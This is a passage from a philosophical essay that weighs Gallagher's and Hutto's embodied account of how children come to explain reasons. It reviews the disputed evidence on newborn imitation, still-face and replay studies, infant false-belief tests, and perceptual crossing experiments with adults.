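Hutto's point here reflects a more radical view. He and the philosopher Erik Myin have argued that basic minds, such as those of animals and young infants, have no content. A mental state has content if it represents things as being a certain way, so that it could be true or false. The woman's belief that her sister will sell the clock has content, and it is false. On Hutto's view, a baby responds to the world in ways that evolution and experience have shaped, but she does not represent it as being a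 certain way. He thinks she begins to have mental states with content when she learns language and the public practices that go with it.

Gallagher's account seems to credit babies with more than Hutto's does. He and Varga allow that our perception of other people can be wrong, as when a liar fools us. Suppose a father growls playfully and his baby starts to cry. If babies perceive anger, she has misperceived her father. Hutto could say that her response was inappropriate, but not that anything in her mind was false.

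The disagreement affects how large a step children must take to reach narrative. If babies already perceive intentions and emotions, stories can build on what they perceive. But if Hutto is right, children have to get from responses that are neither true nor false to sentences that can be true or false. In *Limited engagements and narrative extensions*, Hutto accepts that accounts of the mind that do without representations cannot explain how people make sense of reasons, and he explains this through narrative practice instead. De Bruin and de Haan treat this as part of a wider problem that De Jaegher and Tom Froese call "the cognitive gap", the difficulty of extending an account of basic interaction to the most advanced kinds of thought.

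### Following a story before explaining reasons

The psychologist Janet Astington objected to any theory on which children learn about minds from stories. She argued that children need to know what the characters think and feel to follow a story, so they must already have a theory of mind. Gallagher and Hutto reply that the embodied base is enough to get children started. Children can respond to a character's fear and see what he is trying to do, as they do with the people around them, and learn about his reasons later. Hutto adds that children's first picture books show only objects, emotions and actions.

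Gallagher and Hutto also cite an experiment by Carol Feldman, Jerome Bruner and colleagues. One group of adults received a story that mentioned what the characters thought and felt, and another received the same story without the mental terms. The two groups retold it in almost the same way, agreeing on the gist and the order of events. Gallagher and Hutto take this as evidence that people can understand a story without access to the characters' minds. But these were adults, who could easily have supplied the missing thoughts. If you read that a man searched every pocket and then went back to the restaurant, you can infer that he thought he had left something there. The picture-book example is better evidence because it concerns children who cannot yet explain reasons.

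### Four meanings of dependence

Gallagher and Hutto write that primary intersubjectivity "underpins" our later practices of explaining and predicting what people think. That could mean several things:

- Developmental dependence: children have the base first and use it to acquire narrative competence.
- Enabling dependence: the base has to be working whenever someone follows or gives a reason-explanation.
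- Constitutive dependence: using the base is part of following or giving a reason-explanation.
- Semantic dependence: words such as "want" and "believe" get their meaning from the base.

The terms "enabling" and "constitutive" come from *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher, 2010), which distinguishes three roles that interaction can play in social understanding. Interaction can be an enabling condition, a constituent, or a contextual factor, which affects an ability without being necessary for it. When a choir sings, for example, the acoustics of the hall are a contextual factor, the air is an enabling condition and the voices are constituents. The same distinction applies to the embodied base's role in narrative. The base might be only a contextual factor, in which case it would make us better at explaining reasons, but we could still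 explain them without it.

The boundaries are less clear than the choir example suggests, since breathing could be said either to enable singing or to be part of it. In *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, Herschbach criticises the taxonomy for not drawing its distinctions clearly and proposes a mechanistic explanation instead. Schönherr (2016) rejects De Jaegher's claim that interaction has a constitutive role. He also criticises the view, which he attributes to Gallagher and Hutto, that low-level processes alone drive our social interactions.

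None of the four kinds of dependence follows from Gallagher's claim that the base remains our usual way of understanding people. De Bruin and de Haan count this as one sense in which the base is primary, but it only concerns how often we use the base. Most people walk much more often than they swim, yet they don't need to walk to swim.

### Whether children need the base to learn

Of the four kinds of dependence, developmental dependence has the strongest evidence. Both kinds of intersubjectivity are in place before regular storytelling of the relevant kind, which Hutto says is usually well under way by the ages of three and four. The order alone proves little, since one ability can come before another without being needed for it, but Hutto and Gallagher also explain how the earlier abilities lead to the later one. On their account, a parent teaches a child about reasons by attending to a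 story with her, and the child takes an interest because she already responds to people's feelings. They also say that language depends on some of the same early abilities.

Narrative competence also requires other abilities. Gallagher's account, as de Bruin and de Haan present it, begins with a sense of the order of events. One-year-olds can remember a new sequence of two or three actions for several days. Children then learn to refer to themselves as "I", and between 18 and 24 months they begin to form memories of their own past. Finally, they need to reflect on such events and decide how they fit together. None of this is obviously a matter of perceiving or engaging with other people, so the embodied base could be necessary for learning to tell stories without being sufficient.

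The best test would be to find people who had missed much of the usual bodily exchange and see how well they could later explain people's reasons for acting. Research with deaf and autistic people comes closest. If some of them acquired the skill at the normal age, that would weaken the claim that children have to learn it through the embodied base. It would show that there was another way to learn it, but it would not refute Hutto, who only says how children normally learn.

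If children develop narrative competence from an embodied base, that implies little about a creature that has stories but no such base. The creature could not have learned to explain reasons as a child does, but it might have learned in some other way, just as people can learn Latin from a grammar book although the Romans learned it from their parents.

### Whether we need the base each time

Enabling dependence implies that adults still rely on the abilities they had as babies when they explain why the woman took the clock. Gallagher and Hutto come close to this claim when they adopt the psychologist Daniel Stern's layered model of development, in which early forms of understanding continue to operate alongside later ones. But the early forms could continue to operate without being necessary for the later ones.

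They also describe a brain-imaging study by Jean Decety and Thierry Chaminade, in which people watched actors tell sad or neutral stories as if from experience. Sad stories increased activity in brain areas associated with emotion, but not when the actor's expression clashed with the story. Gallagher and Hutto suggest that such a conflict disrupts understanding. They may be right, but the viewers rated the actor's mood and likeability and didn't have to explain anyone's reasons. Even if a clashing expression disrupts understanding, it doesn't follow that we need to see a face to understand a story, since people understand novels without seeing one.

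Currie offers a better argument for enabling dependence, because it applies to written stories. In Hutto's summary, Currie holds that engaging with a narrative often involves taking on an attitude that the narrative invites, through processes of imitation and emotional response that are also at work in joint attention. So a reader who is alone with a book could be using part of the embodied base. This makes the claim more plausible but also weaker, because the reader would need only a capacity she once used with other people, not someone to interact with now. And she may not have to take on any such attitude to work out why a character went home early.

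A person who could no longer respond to other people's expressions and feelings, but could still explain unfamiliar actions by their reasons, would be a counterexample to the claim that narrative competence requires the embodied base. If her explanations were only somewhat worse than before, the base would be a contextual factor.

If narrative competence has an enabling dependence on the embodied base, a creature without that base might repeat explanations it had come across, but it should not be able to work out new ones reliably. This prediction is testable, provided that we don't dismiss every success as imitation. However, evidence from people can only show what people need, and another kind of creature might do the same thing by other means, just as fish use gills instead of lungs to get oxygen.

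### Whether the base is part of the skill

Constitutive dependence is harder to support. Gallagher and Hutto say that when we understand someone's reasons, we understand her as a whole person in a situation, rather than as a series of inner states. In *Self-interpretation and social cognition*, Gallagher (2018) similarly argues that understanding yourself through narrative involves rich knowledge of your own bodily skills and emotional life. However, these points show only that stories are often about embodied people, and you can follow a biography of a dancer without dancing yourself.

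de Bruin and de Haan have an argument on the other side. They point out that the abilities Gallagher considers necessary for narrative all involve stepping back from what is going on around you. You have to think about what is past, for example, and treat yourself as someone you can describe. A two-year-old who uses a banana as a telephone is already beginning to do this. De Bruin and de Haan also note that Gallagher explains how we reflect on our own lives by appealing to the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's "interpreter", a mechanism in the left hemisphere that constructs hypotheses about why we have just acted as we did. This is a long way from a baby and her mother smiling at each other.

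Their solution is to broaden the idea of interaction to include withdrawing from direct engagement and returning to it. If the woman explained herself to her sister in person, she might begin with the will, see her sister's face harden, and talk about their father instead. Each stage of her explanation would depend on her sister's reaction to the one before. The exchange between them would then plausibly be part of the explaining, especially since Hutto says that people construct such accounts in conversation. But she could also explain herself by putting the same reasons in a letter, so the base is at most a constituent of one way of using the skill.

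Refuting constitutive dependence outright would require a genuine reason-explanation in which the embodied base played no part. Such a case would be difficult to find among human beings, because even a person writing a letter has a body and a history of dealing with others. If a creature without the base seemed to give good reason-explanations, a defender would deny that they were reason-explanations at all and say that the creature's behavior merely resembled the human skill. Tests of performance therefore can't settle the matter by themselves. The defender has to say what the creature lacks, and can't simply answer "a body", because whether a body is necessary is the point at issue.

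### Whether mental words get their meaning from the base

A better answer, based on semantic dependence, may be that the creature's words would lack their usual meaning. On this view, a child learns what "sad" means partly by seeing sad faces and being sad. Someone who had never felt sadness or seen it in others could only follow rules for using the word, without understanding it.

Hutto provides some support for this, though he is arguing about something else. Many theory theorists think that words such as "believe" and "desire" get their meaning entirely from how they connect with each other and with other terms in the principles we use to explain what people do. Hutto objects that children understand "want" before "believe", and understand both before they can explain actions by reasons. If so, at least part of the meaning must come from another source. The embodied base is an obvious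 candidate for some words, since babies reach for what they want and see others do the same long before they can talk about it.

A reason-explanation needs a belief as well as a desire, but the embodied base is a less obvious source of meaning for "believe" than for "sad". Gallagher and Hutto suggest that children come to understand belief through conversations in which people disagree, which they see as a natural extension of pretend play. Hutto thinks that children learn from conversation what kind of thing can follow the words "she believes that". These explanations rely heavily on language. They may presuppose the base, since conversation does, but the base does not supply the meaning of "believe" in the way that seeing a sad face might help to supply the meaning of "sad".

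Hutto's view that basic minds lack content makes it harder to explain how a baby's responses contribute to the meaning of the words she learns later, since the responses have no content to pass on. They could still be necessary for meaning, because people who did not respond to each other in similar ways might never establish a shared use for a word like "angry". Gallagher can offer a simpler explanation, that the child learns the word as a name for something she can already see.

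Semantic dependence would be hard to defend if someone who had never experienced a mental state could use the word for it as well as anyone else, including in new situations, and draw the right conclusions from it. Its defenders could reply that she had learned the meaning from people who had experienced the state, much as you can talk about quarks because physicists have worked out what they are. But they would be conceding a lot, since a creature could then learn the meaning of mental words through language alone.

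The version of "Little Red Riding Hood" with neutral symbols illustrates what semantic dependence predicts for a creature that has only stories. After enough such stories, the creature could learn that a character who stands in one relation to a healthy grandmother and another to a basket of treats usually sets off through the woods. It could also predict what she would do if somebody told her that her grandmother had already recovered. But it would not know that the story was about wanting and believing. A model trained on text has the actual words and their connections to millions of others, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for it to know what the words mean.

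## Experiments with infants

Gallagher's account of the embodied base relies largely on experiments with babies. Psychologists have since repeated many of these experiments, with mixed results. They disagree about how early babies respond to people as people, and about how much babies have to understand about someone to respond as they do.

### Newborn imitation

Psychologists in the 1970s generally followed Jean Piaget in thinking that babies cannot imitate facial gestures until they are about 8 to 12 months old. A baby can see an adult's tongue but not her own, so to copy the adult she has to match something she sees with something she only feels. In *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, Meltzoff and Moore (1977) reported that babies between 12 and 21 days old could do this. An adult put out his tongue, opened his mouth or made some other gesture, and the experimenters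 counted the gestures the babies made next. The first experiment included only six babies.

Young babies often put out their tongues unprompted, and may do so more when excited. Meltzoff and Moore therefore asked whether babies put out their tongues more after seeing a tongue than after seeing an open mouth, and whether the reverse was true of mouth opening. By this standard, babies may count as imitating a gesture even if they make a different one more often. In Meltzoff and Moore's 1994 study, babies who watched an adult open his mouth put out their tongues more than twice as often as they opened their own mouths. The study still counted as evidence that they imitated mouth opening, because these babies held their mouths open for longer than babies in the comparison conditions. *Neonatal Imitation* (Vincini, Jhang and colleagues, 2017), which Gallagher co-wrote, gives this example.

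Gallagher relied on research into newborn imitation for years. Gallagher (2014), in *The cruel and unusual phenomenology of solitary confinement*, still cited it as evidence that infants can interact with others just after birth. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* criticises him and several like-minded philosophers for presenting newborn imitation as a robust finding. An earlier review had found no effect in 63% of the conditions tested. Even for tongue protrusion, the gesture with the best record, 48% of experiments found no effect.

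In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) report a much larger test. They recruited 106 babies and tested them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. At each age, an experimenter presented four facial gestures, two hand gestures, three sounds and two moving objects, each for a minute. The objects were a spoon that poked out of a tube like a tongue and a box that opened like a mouth. The researchers could compare how often babies stuck out their tongues when the experimenter did so with how often they did it in response to the ten other gestures, sounds and objects. The main analysis used the 64 babies with enough usable data.

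Oostenbroek and colleagues found no evidence that the babies imitated any of the gestures. The babies put out their tongues more often in response to a tongue than to the objects, the hands or the sounds, but not significantly more often than in response to an opening mouth, a happy face or a sad face. If the researchers had compared the tongue only with the opening mouth, as many earlier experimenters did, they would have found apparent imitation at 1 week and again at 9 weeks, but if they had used only the happy face, they would have found none at any age.

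Meltzoff, Murray and eleven other researchers (2018) replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listing eleven faults in the study's design. For example, eleven demonstrations in a row are a lot for a newborn, some of the babies were drowsy, and each gesture was shown for 30 seconds at most. One of the demonstrations was the vowel "ee", which newborns cannot produce. Only 25 of the 106 babies completed every part of the study.

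Meltzoff and colleagues also reanalysed the data and found that, at all four ages, the babies put out their tongues significantly more often in response to a tongue than they did, on average, in response to the ten alternatives. The effects were fairly small, with a Cohen's d between 0.24 and 0.40, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

They are right that the original criterion was severe. If imitation is real and each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it, two of the ten comparisons would still miss it on average. At 9 weeks, the babies passed nine of the ten and failed only the one with the happy face. But the average across all ten doesn't separate copying from a general response to faces, because four of the alternatives were objects or hand movements. If babies put out their tongues at any lively face, these four would bring the average down, and babies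 who weren't copying anything would appear to imitate. The best way to tell the two apart is to compare the tongue with other faces, and over the whole study the babies put out their tongues no more often in response to the tongue than to three of those faces. A general response to lively faces doesn't fully explain the results either, since the experimenter's face also moved when she made the sounds, and the babies put out their tongues less often then.

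In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers on babies up to six weeks old. On average, the babies imitated, and the effect was quite large (d = 0.68), but results varied widely between studies. They tested thirteen features of method that earlier reviewers had thought important, such as how long the demonstration lasted and how the baby was held. None of these explained the variation, but the researchers' institution did. Six of the sixteen research groups consistently found imitation, and the others did not.

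The least precise studies also tended to report the largest effects, and there were no equally imprecise studies with null results to balance them. We would expect this pattern if researchers had run small studies, found no imitation and left the results unpublished. Davis's co-authors include Oostenbroek and most of her team, so they were not neutral. But their 2016 study, which supplied 225 of the 336 results, made no significant difference to the average.

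Davis and colleagues leave two explanations open. The successful laboratories may be doing something right that they do not report, or researchers may have had so much freedom in how they collected and analysed data that they found an effect that isn't there. The specialists' advice does not help much, because it conflicts. Meltzoff and Moore say that babies should not see the experimenter before the test, while Vincini and colleagues recommend giving the baby time to settle with her. More than half of the studies didn't report whether they had controlled this earlier contact.

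*Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* reports that newborns do imitate, and argues that most of the failures to find imitation involved babies more than a week old. Age might explain those failures, but it would make Meltzoff and Moore's original result harder to understand, because their youngest babies were 12 days old. Newborn imitation may turn out to be real, but a theory of social understanding should not depend on it yet.

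### What the theory loses if newborns do not imitate

Doubts about newborn imitation threaten Meltzoff's theory more than Gallagher's. Meltzoff (2005) argues that imitation leads to an understanding of other minds, starting from an innate link between seeing an action and performing it. In his view, babies recognise that other people act as they do, and later infer that they have similar minds too. If so, babies who imitate more at birth might show better social skills later. Oostenbroek's team followed 71 of the babies in their study to 18 months and measured joint attention, later imitation and whether the children recognised themselves in a mirror. Tongue protrusion did not predict any of these abilities, even when the team scored it in a way that favoured imitation, and the average correlation was about 0.03.

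Gallagher rejects Meltzoff's inference from similarity, so he doesn't need newborns to recognise that others are like them. He and his co-authors now describe the evidence for newborn imitation as "not compelling", though they think it may still prove to be real. They consider two explanations of the findings the most promising:

- According to the arousal hypothesis, young babies put out their tongues when something excites them. Flashing lights, dangling toys and classical music have the same effect.
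- According to the association hypothesis, seeing a movement makes a baby more likely to produce a similar one that she already makes spontaneously, without comparing herself with the adult.

The association hypothesis would help Gallagher. He thinks that we see the goal of someone's action because we have performed similar actions ourselves, and that we don't need to notice the similarity. Newborn imitation would then be an early example of the same process.

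Vincini and colleagues suggest that tongue protrusion could help to start an interaction even if the arousal hypothesis is correct. A parent's lively face excites the baby, and the baby's response encourages the parent to continue. This is plausible, but the baby would respond the same way to a dangling toy. At this stage, only the parent would be treating it as an exchange between two people. Under this hypothesis, Gallagher would have to give up newborn imitation as evidence that people understand each other bodily from birth, and base his account of primary intersubjectivity on what babies do in the following weeks and months.

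### Responding to a live partner

The best-known evidence from those months comes from the still-face procedure, which Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978. A mother plays with her baby as usual, then holds her face still without speaking or touching the baby, and then plays again. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, babies react reliably from 2 months. They look at their mother less and show less pleasure while she is unresponsive. Judi Mesman and colleagues confirmed this in a 2009 meta-analysis. They also found that babies became more distressed when the mother's face was still and had not fully recovered when she began to play again.

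The effect may begin much earlier. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, tested 84 babies in their first days of life and again a day or so later. Both times, the babies looked away more and cried more when the face was still, and they went on looking away afterwards. This could be better evidence than imitation that newborns respond to how people behave towards them. But Nagy is also one of Meltzoff's co-authors in the dispute about imitation, where results have depended on the laboratory, so it would be good for other groups to repeat the experiment.

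Babies in very different societies notice a still face, but their reactions differ. *Universality without uniformity* compared 3-month-olds in Münster, Germany, with babies from Kichwa families in rural Ecuador. Both groups looked less at the experimenter when she stopped responding. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the drop was larger among the Kichwa babies. *Cultural Variation in Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Infants* found that babies in the UK and in both urban and rural Uganda showed less pleasure during the still-face phase. Their distress increased in the UK and in urban Uganda, but not measurably in rural Uganda. Gallagher often cites how upset babies become, but the loss of interest and pleasure may be the more general reaction.

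When a mother holds a still face, she stops responding, but she also stops smiling, moving and talking, and a baby might simply miss the smiles. Lynne Murray and Trevarthen dealt with this problem in 1985 by connecting mothers and babies through closed-circuit television. Each baby first saw the mother live on the screen, and the two could respond to each other. The experimenters then replayed the recording of the mother, who was just as lively as before, but her behaviour no longer fitted the baby's. *Social implications arise in embodied music cognition research* reports that the babies looked at their mothers significantly less during the replay. The study included only four babies, all about 2 months old.

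The experiment included so few babies that it needed repeating. The babies may also have responded differently to the replay because they were tired, since it came after the live exchange. Philippe Rochat and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment in 1998 and found no reliable sign that 2-month-olds could tell the live mother from the replay. The following year, Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues used a better design, switching from live to replay and back to live without a break. The 2-month-olds lost interest during the replay and regained it when the live exchange returned, which would not be expected if they were merely tired. In 2004, Kjell Morten Stormark and Hanne Braarud also found that babies between 2 and 4 months old responded differently to the live and replayed exchanges. So Murray and Trevarthen were probably right, though the effect is fragile at 2 months.

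These experiments are among the best evidence for primary intersubjectivity, because babies see a lively face in both conditions and can only tell them apart by how the mother's behaviour fits with their own. But the experiments do not show that babies understand what their mother feels or intends. Babies of about this age can also notice that a mobile above the cot moves when they kick, and they might dislike losing control of anything interesting. Gallagher can reply that slightly older babies prefer imperfect responses, which are more like a person's than a mobile's. This would suggest that babies have some expectations about people in particular, but it would leave open how far having those expectations amounts to seeing the mother's feelings in her face.

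### Completing a failed action

The experiments with older infants test what the infants understand about someone's goal. In 1995, Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried to do something with an object and failed. For instance, the adult tried to pull apart a small dumbbell, but his hand slipped off each time. When the children got the dumbbell, many pulled it apart. They did this about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than children who had seen him handle the dumbbell without trying to pull it apart.

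If the children had only been copying movements, they would have let their hands slip off too. Meltzoff also built a mechanical device with pincers that made the same movements as the adult's hands at the same place on the dumbbell. Children who watched the device were much less likely to pull the dumbbell apart than children who watched the adult.

Meltzoff took this as evidence that the children understood the adult's intention. In 2002, Chi-Tai Huang, Cecilia Heyes and Tony Charman suggested that the demonstration might instead draw children's attention to the relevant parts of the toy, or show them what the toy could do. The comparison with the pincers makes these explanations less likely but does not rule them out, because children may pay closer attention to a person than to a machine.

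If Meltzoff is right, the children understood what the adult was trying to do. Gallagher would say they saw it in the pull of his hands and the shape of the toy, while a theory theorist would say they inferred an intention from the movement. The experiment fits both accounts. The goal was also very simple. A child could know that the man wanted to pull the dumbbell apart without knowing why, and she would need to know why to explain his action by his reasons.

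### False belief in infancy

Research on false belief poses a more serious problem for Gallagher. He and Hutto think that children begin to understand beliefs through language and conversation. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported evidence that seemed to show that 15-month-olds understand beliefs, before they can say more than a few words.

Their experiment measured surprise by looking time, since infants usually look longer at something they did not expect. Infants watched an actor hide a toy in either a green box or a yellow one. In some versions, the toy then moved to the other box while the actor couldn't see it. She then reached into one of the boxes. When she had missed the move, the infants looked longer if she reached into the box where the toy really was. They seemed to expect her to look where she had left it, even though three-year-olds usually fail the standard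 false-belief test.

Gallagher explains such results by what the infant has seen the actor do, without appealing to beliefs. Having seen what the actor looked at and handled, the infant sees the green box as the place where the actor is ready to reach. The actor did not interact with the toy after it moved, so its new position doesn't change what the infant expects her to do. In 2005, Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman proposed a simpler explanation, that infants might expect people to look for an object where they last saw it. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) mention the possibility that infants pass some of these tests by tracking only whether the other person knows something. An infant might realise that the actor doesn't know where the toy is, and expect her to get it wrong, without attributing any particular belief to her.

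These explanations are hard to choose between because they usually predict the same looking behavior. Gallagher's is attractive because it uses abilities he already attributes to infants. But he has to accept that the infant keeps track of something the actor missed, and adjusts her expectations when the actor's view of the situation differs from her own. Someone who thinks infants attribute beliefs could say that this is most of what attributing a simple belief involves.

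Researchers have also tested toddlers by recording where they look before an actor moves. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported in 2007 that two-year-olds looked in advance to where an actor with a false belief would reach. Kaltefleiter (2022) lists several later studies that supported this finding, and describes the view, partly based on them, that children have the same basic understanding of minds from infancy onwards. On this view, young children fail the standard test for some reason other than a lack of understanding. Powell and colleagues note that only watching demands much less of a child than answering questions.

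Later attempts to replicate the findings began to fail. Southgate and Csibra themselves took part in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021). It concluded that the procedure did not reliably lead toddlers to predict what the actor would do, and so could not show whether they understood her false belief. Other teams have failed to get the expected results even from adults. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of test. The test that recorded anticipatory looks and the one based on spontaneous communication with the child both failed to give the expected result.

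The failure of the communication test bears on Gallagher's complaint that psychologists treat children as mere observers. If that were the only problem, toddlers should have done better when they took part, but they did not. However, this was only one test, and there are many ways to involve a child. *Do infants understand false beliefs?* reviews the evidence from surprise, anticipatory looking and interaction, and concludes that it is still an open question whether infants have a full theory of mind.

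The largest attempt to settle the matter is ManyBabies 2, in which laboratories around the world use the same procedure. The preprint *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports its results. The project began with a more basic distinction than false belief, testing whether people's anticipatory looks differ when someone knows where a thing is and when they don't. The looks of 703 adults clearly differed, but those of 521 toddlers between 18 and 27 months old did not. In pilot studies, however, toddlers of this age had looked ahead to where a character was going. It remains unclear whether toddlers fail to track what others know or whether this method fails to detect that they do.

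These failures help Gallagher in one way. If 15-month-olds could attribute beliefs, children would understand one of the two main components of a reason long before anyone could teach them with stories, and he and Hutto would have to explain how. Weaker evidence for that ability leaves them less to explain. But the ManyBabies result is also a problem for Gallagher's own reading, which is that infants expect an actor to behave differently depending on what she has seen. On this measure, toddlers did not. If he blames the method, he can't also count the failures as evidence that toddlers do not attribute beliefs.

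### Links between early interaction and later understanding

Together, the experiments support a modest version of primary and secondary intersubjectivity. By about 2 or 3 months, babies notice whether a partner is responding to them, and by 18 months they can often tell what someone is trying to do. None of the experiments tested whether children need these abilities, or early exchanges with their mothers, to explain people's reasons later.

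Studies that followed the same children for several years have found some connections between early social interaction and later theory of mind. In 2000, Charman and colleagues reported that children who engaged in more joint attention at 20 months did better on theory-of-mind tests at 44 months, but their sample was very small. In 2002, Elizabeth Meins and colleagues recorded mothers playing with their 6-month-olds. Children whose mothers often made fitting comments about what they were thinking or feeling, such as saying that a baby was bored with a toy, tended to do better on theory-of-mind tests at about age four.

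Rechele Brooks and Meltzoff reported in 2015 that babies who were better at following an adult's gaze at 10½ months used more words for mental states at 2½ years, and that children who used more of these words did better on theory-of-mind tests at 4½. Learning these words may therefore be how early gaze following is connected to later theory of mind. Gallagher and Hutto would predict something close to this, since they hold that children use their early embodied skills to enter conversations, where they learn about beliefs. Gopnik and Wellman could explain the same result by saying that a child who follows people's gaze collects more evidence for her theory, and that language gives her still more.

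All these findings are correlations, and several other things could produce them. A mother who talks to her 6-month-old about his thoughts will probably still be doing so when he is three, and the later conversations may be what helps him. Parents and children also share genes, and a child who learns language quickly may do well at every stage. A correlation between two early measures also can't show how well babies will later understand a story. For example, *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions* cites a study in which babies with more responsive mothers showed much more pleasure before and after the still-face phase (correlations of 0.70 and 0.64).

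Most of these studies also end with false-belief questions or similar tests, which measure only some of the abilities needed to explain a person's reasons for acting. A better study would ask five-year-olds to explain unfamiliar actions in terms of what a character wanted and believed, and compare their answers with records of how the same children interacted as babies.

An experiment could also test whether the correlation is causal. Researchers could teach a randomly chosen group of parents to respond more closely to their babies, leave another group to carry on as usual, and test the children's explanations years later. If the children in the first group did better, we would know that early interaction helps. But the other babies would still have had a great deal of ordinary contact with their parents, so we still would not know whether a child could learn to explain reasons without any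 such contact.

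## Experiments with adults in live interaction

In Murray and Trevarthen's replay, the mother was as lively as before, but her behaviour no longer fitted her baby's. Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart reported an equivalent experiment with adults in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009). Their experiment, which placed two blindfolded people on a virtual line, is the one Gallagher and his co-authors cite as evidence that interaction can be part of social understanding.

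### Partner, shadow and fixed object

Lenay and Stewart (2012) give further details in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*. Ten pairs took part, with the partners in separate rooms. The line was 600 pixels long, and its ends joined to form a circle. Each participant could feel the partner's sensor, a shadow that stayed 50 pixels to one side of it, and a fixed object that the partner could not feel. All three were the same width, and small pins pressed against the participant's finger in the same way for each. When the two sensors met, both people felt it, but when someone touched a shadow, the partner felt nothing.

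Participants did not know that the moving object was copying their partner. Lenay and Stewart matched each click to what the participant had touched in the previous two seconds.

| | Partner | Shadow | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of contacts | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to contacts | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

A figure of 1 in the last row would mean that people clicked on something as often as expected from how often they touched it. They clearly recognised the fixed object and avoided clicking on it, but they were no better at telling the partner from the shadow than if they had clicked at random on things that moved. With the fixed object left out, the partner accounted for 78% of contacts and 74% of clicks.

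### Why pairs succeed when individuals cannot tell the difference

People who feel something on the line tend to turn back to find it again. If you touch your partner's sensor, she feels the contact too, so you both turn back, meet again and turn back again. The two of you may drift along the line while staying together. Lenay and Stewart call this an attractor, a pattern that a system tends to settle into. If you touch her shadow instead, you turn back but she carries on as before, and the shadow moves with her.

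Participants usually clicked after feeling several touches in quick succession from something they couldn't locate in one place. This rule is sensible because another person who is looking for you will stay nearby and keep moving. But if your partner is 50 pixels to your left, moving back and forth over her own fixed object, her shadow will move back and forth over you, and you will probably click on it.

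Lenay and Stewart then tested whether individuals could learn to use what the pair achieved together. They replaced the pins with three sounds (a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell), one for each thing on the line. Twenty participants explored the line for two minutes at a time and then said which sound belonged to their partner. They were right 65% of the time in the first session and 85% of the time in the fourth. Since they nearly always identified the fixed object, they would have been right about 50% of the time by guessing between the other two.

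These participants learned which sound was the partner's, but they could have done so just by noticing which of the two moving things they heard more often. The interaction made the partner's sound more frequent, and each participant could then identify it alone.

### Playing as a team

In the original experiment, you could find your partner without helping her find you. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Using minimal human-computer interfaces for studying the interactive development of social awareness*, describe an easy way to do this. You stay still and click once something touches you repeatedly, because only a person looking for you is likely to do that. Meanwhile, your partner can't tell you apart from a fixed object.

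Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) ran a team version of the experiment in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, telling 17 pairs to help each other. Each pair played 15 one-minute trials, and each player could click once per trial. A correct click won the team a point and a wrong one lost a point, but players did not learn their scores until the study was over. Median accuracy was 92%. Of the 382 clicks with an identifiable target, 338 were on the partner, 33 on the shadow and 11 on the fixed object.

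This time, players seemed able to tell the partner from the shadow. They clicked after 1.17% of their contacts with the partner, 0.65% of those with the shadow and 0.20% of those with the fixed object. These percentages are low because players made about a hundred contacts for every click. But most of their accuracy still came from how much time partners spent together. The partner accounted for 85% of all contacts with moving things, so players who clicked on these at random would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with the actual figure of 91%.

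Froese and colleagues attribute the improvement over the original experiment to cooperation. They may be right, but they also allowed only one click per trial and penalised mistakes, which could have encouraged players to wait for better evidence. All the pairs played under the same rules, so the experiment cannot separate these effects.

The researchers also measured how much players took turns in the ten seconds before a click. If C₁ is the time during which only the first player moved, C₂ the time during which only the second did, and T the whole period, the score is 4C₁C₂/T². It is 1 if each player moves alone for half the time, and 0 if either never moves alone. The average was 0.23 before clicks in trials where both players clicked correctly, 0.14 before correct clicks by only one player, and 0.11 before wrong clicks. Even the highest average is modest, since two players would score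 0.23 if each moved alone for about 24% of the time.

After each trial in which they clicked, players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (clear experience). The average was 3.11 when both players clicked correctly, 2.75 when only one did, and 2.89 for wrong clicks. Players who found their partner without being found themselves therefore felt the partner's presence no more clearly than players who clicked on the wrong thing. One player clicked correctly all 11 times but always reported no experience of the partner. The difference between joint successes and wrong clicks was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded this player.

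Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, repeated the experiment with ten pairs in Mexico City. Only 72% of the clicks were correct, and there was no compelling evidence that players became more accurate on average over 20 trials. But the ratings followed a similar pattern. Players reported a clear experience for 44% of correct clicks when their partner was also correct, 20% of correct clicks when the partner was not, and 16% of incorrect clicks. Hermans and colleagues tested adolescents with a shorter version and also found that the experience was strongest when both players were right.

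Froese and his co-authors conclude that each player's experience depends partly on what the two players do together. They also suggest that the players might share a single experience and that their brain activity might synchronise. But they did not record brain activity, and they found no clear direct link between how close together two players clicked and how clearly they felt each other's presence. The ratings also have a simpler explanation. A good exchange gives both players plenty of responsive contact, so both are likely to click correctly and to feel that somebody is there. We would expect the same pattern if each player's experience depended only on her own brain and the touches she received.

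### Whether the interaction is part of the understanding

Everyone in this dispute can accept that interaction explains why the partners found each other so often, but they disagree about whether it is also a constituent of social understanding. De Jaegher and colleagues hold that interaction can complement mechanisms in the individual and even replace them.

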